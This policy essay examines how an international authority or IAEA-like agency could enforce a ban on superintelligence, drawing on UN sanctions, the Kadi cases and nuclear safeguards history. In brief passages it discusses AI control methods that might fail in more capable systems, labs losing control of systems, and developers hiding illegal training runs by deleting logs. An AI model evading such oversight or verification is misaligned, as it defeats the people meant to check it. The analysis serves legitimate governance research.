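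A similar mistake with AI could be hard to notice. Suppose the authority required every developer to use one method for keeping AI systems under control, and the method had a flaw that appeared only in more capable systems. Every developer's systems would then have the same flaw, and there would be no differently built system to compare them with. The authority could also be too strict and delay useful medicines for decades over a danger that turned out to be small, because no country could lawfully run the experiment that would show how small it was.

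Fear inside the organisation would make errors worse. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan blames such failures partly on concentrated power and partly on subordinates' fear of reporting bad news. Caplan concedes that totalitarian governments could be very effective once they took a problem seriously, as the speed of the Soviet atomic bomb programme showed.

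The argument from experiment holds only when other countries survive a failure and can learn from it, as they did with thalidomide. If five countries each follow a policy with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction, the combined chance is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single shared policy with the same risk. Diversity is therefore valuable when a failure stays within one country but dangerous when one failure kills everyone. This favours a short list of worldwide prohibitions, with the rest of AI policy left to individual states.

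### Capture by the great powers

The states most able to create such a body are also the most able to exempt themselves from it. Gerry Simpson, an international lawyer, calls their privileged position "legalised hegemony". *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013) repeats his 2004 book's definition, in which a powerful elite of states treat one another roughly as equals and hold a superior status that weaker states recognise as a political fact. That status gives them special rights and duties under the system's constitution.

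According to the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights, which introduced a Serbian translation of the book, Simpson traces the pattern through the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations. He also studies the "outlaw states" that the leading powers exclude from the order and subject to sanctions or intervention. The Centre counts Serbia, Iraq, Iran and Afghanistan among them.

The MIRI agreement would closely fit Simpson's definition of legalised hegemony, because the United States and China could change its rules for everyone else. Simpson suggests that one could see the most precautionary form of pre-emptive self-defence as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The agreement relies on a similar doctrine to justify strikes on countries that never joined.

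States outside the leading group have objected to this kind of arrangement since the United Nations began. At San Francisco in 1945, Australia led an attempt to limit the veto and lost, after the great powers made clear they would not accept a Charter without it. Since 2005, African governments have jointly asked for at least two permanent seats on the Security Council with a veto, because the continent has none. Many governments also resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons but forbids the other members to have them.

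The same complaint has already arisen over AI. In 2026, technology executives and the researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke at a Security Council meeting on the existential risks of AI. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, complained in IPS Journal that nobody from the Global South took part except member countries' representatives, and that the briefing left out jobs and inequality. A country with no frontier AI company may reasonably care more about jobs and inequality than about a laboratory losing control of its system.

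These countries do not all want weaker rules. IPS Journal also describes a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than twenty other states for mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Smaller states may have more reason than the great powers to want an agency that can constrain the United States or China, but they would have much less reason to accept one that could constrain only them.

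One defence of great-power privilege is that the alternative may be no order. The Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans, whose work Simpson discusses, accepted that law must recognise some inequalities between states for the legal order to succeed. Brazil would benefit from a ban that prevented its citizens' deaths, even without a vote on it. But the ban would also need Brazil's help, because developers can move chips and researchers between countries, and governments that regard the rules as illegitimate are less likely to look for them.

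### The Resolution 1267 list

The Security Council has already exercised worldwide power over individuals with very few safeguards. In October 1999, it imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan, through Resolution 1267. It later extended the sanctions to people associated with al-Qaeda anywhere in the world. A committee of the Council's fifteen members kept the list of names, and every UN member had to freeze the assets of those listed and bar them from travelling. In the early years, the committee did not have to hear the people it listed or show them the evidence, and they could not appeal to any court at the UN. To get off the list, they needed a government to take up their case, and any committee member could then block their removal because the committee worked by consensus.

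The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN's list, and he sued. A lower EU court largely declined to review a measure that came from the Security Council. The European Court of Justice overturned that decision in September 2008, in *Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council of the European Union*. The judges held that they had to test EU measures against fundamental rights, even measures that carried out a Security Council resolution, though they claimed no power over the resolution itself. They annulled the freeze on Kadi because nobody had told him the evidence against him, but gave the EU three months to correct its procedure.

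The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. He won a second case in 2010, and the European Commission, the EU's Council and the United Kingdom appealed. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended keeping the 2008 principle but reviewing the substance of listings only lightly. In July 2013 the judges chose a stricter test. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that a court must check that each reason has a "solid factual basis" and disregard any that the disclosed evidence does not support. None of the reasons for listing Kadi passed. The UN had already taken him off its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him, according to *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013), published by FDD, an American think tank.

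In December 2009, after the first Kadi judgment and years of similar criticism, the Security Council created its own safeguard, an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the sanctions list. At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and report to the committee. Since 2011, when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council. A single government can therefore no longer keep someone on the list just by objecting.

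The United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) shows that, by September of that year, the committee had granted 71 of the 102 requests that had gone through the full process. This suggests that the committee needed outside pressure to correct its list. In May 2026 it removed a man reportedly killed by a drone in October 2012, as the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) records. The 71 successful requests do not show that 70 per cent of the list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and someone's links to al-Qaeda may have ended since the listing.

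The Ombudsperson's position is still weak. Seven governments did not respond to the office in the two cases it finished in the six months before the 2024 United Nations report, which again raises the office's need for more independence. In June 2024, the Council renewed the office's mandate for only 36 months, while the sanctions have no end date.

Kadi got his first effective remedy from judges who did not answer to the Security Council. No such court would exist outside an authority above all states, so its founders would have to create one within it and protect it. But his case also shows how judicial review can weaken an international order. The European judges struck down a measure that carried out a binding Council decision. An American court could rule that an order to close a data centre violated the Constitution, and the president could cite that ruling as a reason to disobey.

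### What safeguards cost

The founders could limit the authority to a few tasks, such as stopping training runs above a set size. A narrow mandate reduces the scope for abuse and leaves states free to experiment elsewhere. But it may not stay narrow. The 1267 sanctions began in 1999 with the Taliban and now cover Islamic State, which did not then exist in its present form. A fixed limit on computing power also becomes obsolete as methods improve, so somebody must be able to change it. Smaller states that want help with jobs and inequality would also be asking for a wider mandate.

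Another safeguard is to require inspectors, a council and a court to agree before anyone acts. As an invented example, suppose each approves 90 per cent of justified orders and 20 per cent of unjustified ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must agree, fewer than 1 per cent of unjustified orders pass, but so do only 73 per cent of justified ones. If any two are enough, about 10 per cent of unjustified orders and 97 per cent of justified ones pass, which is better on both counts than relying on one body. A great power that put its own people in two of the bodies would remove that independence and defeat the scheme. If it controlled even one body whose approval was always required, it would have a veto.

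Courts work well for orders that the authority can reverse. Kadi could get his money back, and a company can restart a paused training run, so judges could review a pause after it began, but they could not restore a data centre after a missile strike. Evidence is also a problem, because a government that learned of a secret project from a spy might not want to tell a court how it knew. Under the 2013 standard, judges would have to disregard whatever it withheld. The Ombudsperson has partly solved this through 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, though none of those governments was facing an order against its own most valuable industry.

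Expiry dates are the most direct remedy for error because they make an authority justify its powers again from time to time. They also give a great power a regular opportunity to leave. If a ban lapses every five years unless the United States and China both vote to renew it, either can end it by withholding its vote. The founders could reduce this risk by letting emergency orders expire quickly while the basic prohibition continued until a large majority repealed it. But then the prohibition would be the hardest rule to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

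Voting rules mostly affect the risk of capture. The European Union passes most of its laws by a double majority, which requires 55 per cent of member governments representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A similar rule for a global body would prevent either a few large countries or many tiny ones from imposing rules on everyone. But the United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, could easily be outvoted, so it would have little reason to join. Weighting votes by money, as the International Monetary Fund does, would give it more influence. The United States has about 16 per cent of the Fund's votes and can block the most important decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent.

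A more limited rule could stop a state from blocking findings about itself. IPS Journal points to the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so that country cannot block its own report. Under a similar rule, the United States would lose its veto only over findings about American laboratories. Its allies could still block those findings, and a critical report is much easier to accept than an order to stop.

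### The danger of having no such body

Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might itself be the greater disaster. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without drastic action. Somin, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed that even if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent, but he thought the consequences bad enough to make a small risk matter. James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answers that anarchy also carries risks, which people who study catastrophes neglect because of a libertarian bias.

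Whether such an authority would be worth creating depends heavily on how much it would change each risk. Suppose it would cut the risk of extinction this century from 15 per cent to 5, and that a permanent world tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The authority would then be worth creating if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by less than 10 percentage points. Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of tyranny under a single world state is higher, but it covers a thousand years. Over that period, an extinction risk of 15 per cent a century would compound to about 80 per cent. An inspectorate whose members kept their armies would probably carry a much smaller risk of tyranny than a world state, but it would also be less able to stop a great power.

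Bostrom's own 2002 list of existential risks, which the online essay *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* reproduces, includes a repressive global regime and a "misguided world government" that stops technological progress. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he warned of "turnkey totalitarianism", where a surveillance system built for good reasons is already in place when a ruler wants to misuse it.

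Even so, Bostrom questioned Caplan's conclusion. According to a note in Caplan's chapter, he suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. A country that made a breakthrough in AI might use it to subdue all the others. Caplan thought that modern communications would spread any breakthrough too quickly for that. Scher and colleagues estimate that American developers lead the nearest Chinese company by six months, which gives his view some support. But a lead could widen once AI systems do most of the research, and a government that conquered the world this way would rule foreigners who had never had a vote, a court or a charter to limit it.

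## How the International Atomic Energy Agency treats its powerful members

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate that people most often propose copying for AI, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can account for nearly all the nuclear material in Japan or Brazil, but in the United States and China it can inspect only what the government has offered, so it is unlikely to become a world tyranny. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws on the agency's example in its plan for a "pause button" on large training runs.

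The agency's founders did not intend it to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan stalled, largely as a way to spread civilian nuclear technology. The following May, the American secretary of state told Moscow in a note that the proposal was not a measure for controlling atomic weapons. The agency opened in 1957, and from 1970 the NPT gave it most of its inspection work.

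### Seats for the most advanced

A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the agency's important decisions. Under Article VI of the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates ten members as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced country from each region not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22. An elected member must step down after two years, but a designated member can return every year. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states do so, as does India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT.

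Governments have argued over who controls the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board since before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, found in the agency's archives that India warned in 1956 of "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. During a review that began in 1969, the United States acknowledged that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". An amendment adopted in 1984 made room for China and came into force six years later. Another, adopted in 1999, would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but it needs acceptance by two thirds of all members. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had accepted it, and the number required rises as new countries join.

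Some members cannot stand for election because candidates have to belong to a regional group, and groups can refuse to admit a country. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join one before the Far East group let it in after the 2025 General Conference. Mayhew counts twelve countries that still belong to no group.

The great powers have no veto on the Board, however. Each member has one vote, and a majority of those voting decides everything except the budget, which needs two thirds. Russia and China opposed reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 and lost by 23 votes to 3, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. An AI agency with this voting rule could make a formal finding against the United States or China over that country's objection, which the MIRI agreement's two-member council could not do.

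The largest members' financial contributions give them influence beyond what the voting rule provides. The agency's scale of contributions follows the UN's, so the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget, and China's share has grown quickly. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote, but if the United States stopped paying, the agency would lose about a quarter of its income in the meantime. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and withheld its contribution until the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. In September 2025, Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, which Russia and China had co-sponsored. Diplomats told reporters that Washington had raised the possibility of cutting its funding to the agency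 if the resolution passed.

### From an inspector to the Security Council

A country under full safeguards has to tell the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they count and weigh. They install cameras and seals at storage sites to detect any movement of material between visits, and they wipe surfaces for particles that can reveal undeclared work. The agency's benchmark for a single bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of U-235.

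Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens when the inspectors find a breach.

1. They report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board.
2. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to put things right.
3. The Board reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state still does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

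The second step gives the Board considerable discretion, because the Board decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. The agency's own penalties would matter little to a country that builds its own reactors and sells them to others. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto that they lack on the Board.

A member can also leave the agency by written notice, without giving a reason. Leaving would not automatically end its inspections, because they are required by a separate safeguards agreement. In most cases, that agreement lasts as long as the country remains in the NPT.

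### Three kinds of agreement

According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. How much inspectors may see depends on which of three kinds of agreement a state has signed.

| Agreement | Who has one | What inspectors may check | What the agency concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Varies by state; at best, that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
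| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States | Facilities that the agency selects from a list the government draws up | Material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Item-specific | India, Israel, Pakistan | Particular facilities and materials, often imported ones | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |

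The wording for the five nuclear-weapon states, which Nuclear Engineering International quotes in full, covers material "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A government with a voluntary offer agreement can therefore withdraw material from safeguards. Japan could do so only in narrow circumstances, and never to make a weapon.

Voluntary offers to accept inspections began as a commercial concession. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors escaped them. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection too. The United States has since listed more than 200 facilities, but for much of the past two decades the agency has routinely inspected only one, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In the late 2010s,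 the agency's yearly tables listed about a dozen facilities under safeguards across all five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

The agency has a sensible reason for inspecting so little in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows them to make nuclear weapons, so proving that an American power station has not supplied material for one would provide little reassurance, and inspectors are more useful elsewhere.

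After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. By mid-2025 it was in force for 144 states. The American version, in force since 2009, contains almost all of the model text but excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to associated places and information. American officials decide what the exclusion covers, and the agency cannot appeal. China and Russia accepted much less of the model, mainly the duty to report on their nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

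It is technically possible for inspectors to check more without learning how to build a warhead. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the agency worked on equipment that would measure weapons plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met an agreed description. The two governments never used the system. The work is mildly encouraging for AI because it suggests that engineers can reduce the conflict between secrecy and inspection, though governments must still want such inspections.

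France and the United Kingdom, both permanent members of the Security Council, have accepted compulsory inspection of their civilian nuclear industry by the European Commission. Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, the Commission inspects civilian nuclear material in every EU country, and it did so in the United Kingdom until Brexit. In 2004 it ordered the British government to produce a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield, where inspectors could not properly account for the material. However, the treaty exempts defence material, and these inspections came as part of a much larger economic union. The United States and China have no similar arrangement.

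### North Korea and South Korea

The Board has formally found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All were NPT members with the status of non-nuclear-weapon states. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have few obligations to the agency that they could break.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, suggested that there had been several operations. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and the Board studied American satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused access and gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

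The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, with China and Libya voting against. China could have vetoed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it left the agency but promised the United States that it would freeze its plutonium plants, with the agency's inspectors monitoring them, in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

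That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the agency's first warning. How other countries responded to the warnings depended on Washington's willingness to bargain and on China, which feared that North Korea would collapse.

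South Korea had also carried out secret experiments. In 2004, soon after its Additional Protocol came into force, it told the agency that scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. Others had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. States must declare both kinds of work. In November the Board expressed serious concern, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. The Board had reported Libya to the Council that March, though only for information, after Libya voluntarily gave up its programme.

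The agency had good reasons to be lenient, because the quantities were tiny, South Korea cooperated, and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. But South Korea is also a close American ally, and Iran has cited the case ever since as a double standard. We can't easily tell how much the alliance mattered, because South Korea also behaved far better than Iran after the discovery. An AI agency would face the same question if it found a forbidden training run that an allied government blamed on a few careless engineers.

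### India's exemption

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it broke no NPT rule when it tested a bomb in 1974. It had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common conditions for selling nuclear technology. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which excluded India.

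The United States changed its mind about nuclear trade with India in 2005, when it wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and kept the others and its weapons plants closed to inspectors. The agency's Board approved the arrangement in August 2008. On 6 September, after heavy American pressure on reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the suppliers' group exempted India by consensus. India could then buy reactors and fuel while continuing to build bombs.

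Supporters pointed out that the agency would inspect more Indian reactors than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that countries which had given up the bomb to get civilian technology would feel cheated. Both sides were right. The suppliers' embargo had penalized India for decades without a Security Council vote, but it ended once the most powerful supplier wanted something else from India.

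### Russia at Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022 Russian troops seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. No nuclear-weapon state had taken over another country's working nuclear power station before. In September the Agency's Board voted 26 to 2 to tell Russia to leave, with Russia and China against. Russia stayed, and President Putin ordered a Russian company to take over the plant.

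Agency staff have lived at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, though they have often reported that the Russians kept them out of parts of it. They record shelling, check the cooling systems and help arrange local truces so that engineers can mend power lines. One such repair in the autumn of 2025 ended a month without outside electricity, as TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported. A reactor without outside power relies on diesel generators for cooling, so this work may have helped prevent an accident.

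The agency still treats the plant as Ukrainian, so it falls under Ukraine's comprehensive agreement, which lets inspectors account for all the material there. If the agency accepted Russia's claim, the reactors would come under Russia's voluntary offer, and Moscow could decide whether to list them as open to inspection. Under the present system, a great power that annexed territory could thus take the nuclear plants there out of compulsory inspection.

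### Iran and the reversed veto

An Iranian opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, with Russia and China abstaining, and reported it to the Security Council the following February, with both voting in favour. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities. When Iran refused, the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The system worked as it should because all five permanent members wanted roughly the same thing.

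In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and unusually thorough inspections in return for the suspension of sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. The United States faced no penalty for leaving. The agency could verify Iran's compliance but had no means of holding the United States to the deal.

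The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal contained a voting rule called "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that resolution, and so use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions suspended won only four votes in September, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

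Russia and China called the complaint invalid and said they did not recognise the result. The United States did recognise it, and its *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board that November treated the old resolutions as back in force. Snapback thus created a legal duty that two permanent members opposed, but it could not make them stop trading with Iran. It would also be harder to get into an AI treaty, because the United States and China would have to accept its use against themselves, while in 2015 Russia and China only had to accept its use against Iran.

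### Inspection after the bombing

A separate dispute concerned traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. The IAEA had been asking about these since 2019, and its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, dated 31 May 2025, recorded that the questions remained open. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Howard Solomon (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, welcomed the vote on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

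Iran suspended cooperation with the agency within days, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In a statement published by the IAEA (2025), the director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspections had stopped completely and announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume them. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the bombs had not hit, Grossi told the IAEA Board. The Board then passed another resolution demanding answers, and Iran declared the agreement void.

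American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war included further strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran says the attacks made safe access impossible and caused the failures for which the Board blames it. This explains the closed sites but not the uranium traces, which predate the bombing. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight countries abstained.

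Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called Iran's referral to the UN Security Council "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China would block any action (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). With the old sanctions already restored, the Council also had few milder measures left to add.

The agency has lost track of the material that matters most, Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this when the bombing started in June 2025, enough for ten bombs if enriched further to about 90 per cent. The agency thinks that more than 200 kilograms survive at one site, according to The Straits Times. The agency also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared this plant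 on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, when the bombing began.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's report of 13 November said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Libnanews rightly warns that this is a failure of verification and does not prove diversion. Two days after the report, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Washington had met Iran's conditions, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported.

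Iran was still in the NPT in late November 2026. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in March, while parliament was not sitting. They submitted another after the Board's September vote. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would urgently pass a bill once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). In Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, a spokesman for the committee complains that the treaty "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes.

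His complaint is self-serving, given how many of the agency's questions Iran left unanswered, but it still matters for any future inspectorate. A state that declares its facilities gives potential attackers a better list of targets, and in this case the agency could do nothing to a great power that bombed them. China might hesitate to declare its data centres to an AI agency for the same reason, especially if the treaty allowed strikes on violators.

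### The promise to disarm

Under Article VI of the NPT, all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Most countries without nuclear weapons regard this as what the five promised in exchange for the others' agreement not to acquire them. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously interpreted the article as a duty to conclude disarmament talks as well as to hold them.

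The five nuclear-weapon states argue that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline and also mentions general disarmament, and that progress therefore depends on global security. They can also point to the fall in the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, nearly all of it through American and Russian cuts. Critics answer that all five are modernising their weapons, that China is adding to its stock, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026.

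The treaty's text allows both readings, but its enforcement is lopsided. Inspectors check whether Brazil is keeping its promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the Board can report Brazil to the Security Council if it isn't. Nobody inspects American or Chinese disarmament, and no institution is responsible for deciding whether a nuclear-weapon state has broken Article VI.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can press the five recognized nuclear-weapon states at review conferences, which usually meet every five years. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. In return they obtained new promises, including an "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate nuclear arsenals, but the promises set no deadline and carried no penalty. The conferences work by consensus, so any great power can block a final document.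 The United States, Britain and Canada did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Russia did so alone in 2022 because the draft mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

The next conference was due to meet in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months after the United States and Iran went to war. Under the same practice, either country could block any text that blamed it. Even a final document could not have settled the argument over Article VI, because such documents are political commitments and do not amend the treaty.

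### What the inspectors achieve

The agency has still done a great deal of good. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest explain much of this, but regular inspections also help, because they give a government that forgoes the bomb some assurance that its neighbours are doing the same. When South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs, inspectors checked its records and accounted for the material.

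The agency's accurate findings have not restrained a great power that had already decided to act. In early March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later, partly on the claim that such a programme existed, which turned out to be false.

In all these cases the agency is most reliable at establishing facts, often against the wishes of one great power. It detected North Korea's false declaration despite China's reluctance to act on it, and it has kept people inside a plant that Russia holds. But it depends on the great powers for nearly everything that follows a finding, and it needs their consent to examine their own programmes.

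### An IAEA for AI

If governments copied the agency for AI without changing it, the United States and China, as the leading developers, would in practice have permanent places on the board. They would choose which of their data centres to list, exclude anything with national security significance, and veto penalties in the Security Council. Brazil would have to open all its data centres to inspectors. The inspectors would do most of their work in countries that are years behind, and would not see the training runs most likely to cause a catastrophe.

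The national security exclusion would probably cover even more for AI than it does for nuclear power. A reactor that generates electricity is recognisably different from a warhead factory, but the same frontier AI model can write advertisements and plan cyberattacks, so a government could argue that every large training run had direct military significance.

Countries accepted this inequality for nuclear weapons partly because the five already had them and the treaty aimed to stop others from getting them. That reasoning would not apply to a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has it yet. The leading developers would have to accept something like a comprehensive agreement, which the nuclear powers have never accepted for their own weapons programmes.

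Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely less on inspections. They want to control AI chips from the factory onwards, with a registry of owners, licences that expire, and hardware that blocks training above a set limit. Such hardware could prevent a forbidden run, whereas an inspector might discover it only afterwards. These controls resemble the nuclear suppliers' controls more than the agency's inspections, and they have a similar weakness. Countries that make the chips could relax the rules for a friendly country, as the nuclear suppliers did for India, or leave their own chips unlocked. The paper does not assume that governments have the political will for the plan.

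Inspectors would also find AI harder to trace than nuclear work. They could use the North Korean samples to date plutonium work finished before they arrived, because radioactive decay leaves a record that nobody can edit. A company that has trained an illegal model can delete the logs and copy the model to a small drive. Purchase records and electricity bills would remain, but they would not show what the chips had computed.

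Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly review the training limit and that regulators be able to change it quickly. The IAEA's experience supports this. Its Board can settle most questions in an afternoon by majority vote, while the 1999 amendment to its Statute still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. If an AI agency's training limit were written into its treaty, ratifying a change might take decades, and the new limit could be out of date within a year.

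Brazil and Argentina are a better model for Washington and Beijing than the voluntary offers are. Each had a military-backed nuclear programme and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and they invited the IAEA to check everything as well. Neither had to accept more intrusion than its rival. But by then both were run by elected civilian governments that had decided they did not want the weapon.

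## How weapons treaties, trade rules and courts have fared against great powers

Great powers, too, have let foreign inspectors watch them destroy weapons, and they have sometimes obeyed rulings they disliked. Whether this suggests an AI treaty could bind them depends on why they complied.

A government may keep a rule because doing so requires little sacrifice, or because it expects its rival to stop complying if it stops first (reciprocity). It may also fear retaliation from other countries, such as tariffs, or its own laws and courts may compel it to comply. A ban on superintelligence looks fragile if great powers have only ever kept rules that required little sacrifice, but more durable if retaliation has made them give up something they wanted.

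### Chemical weapons

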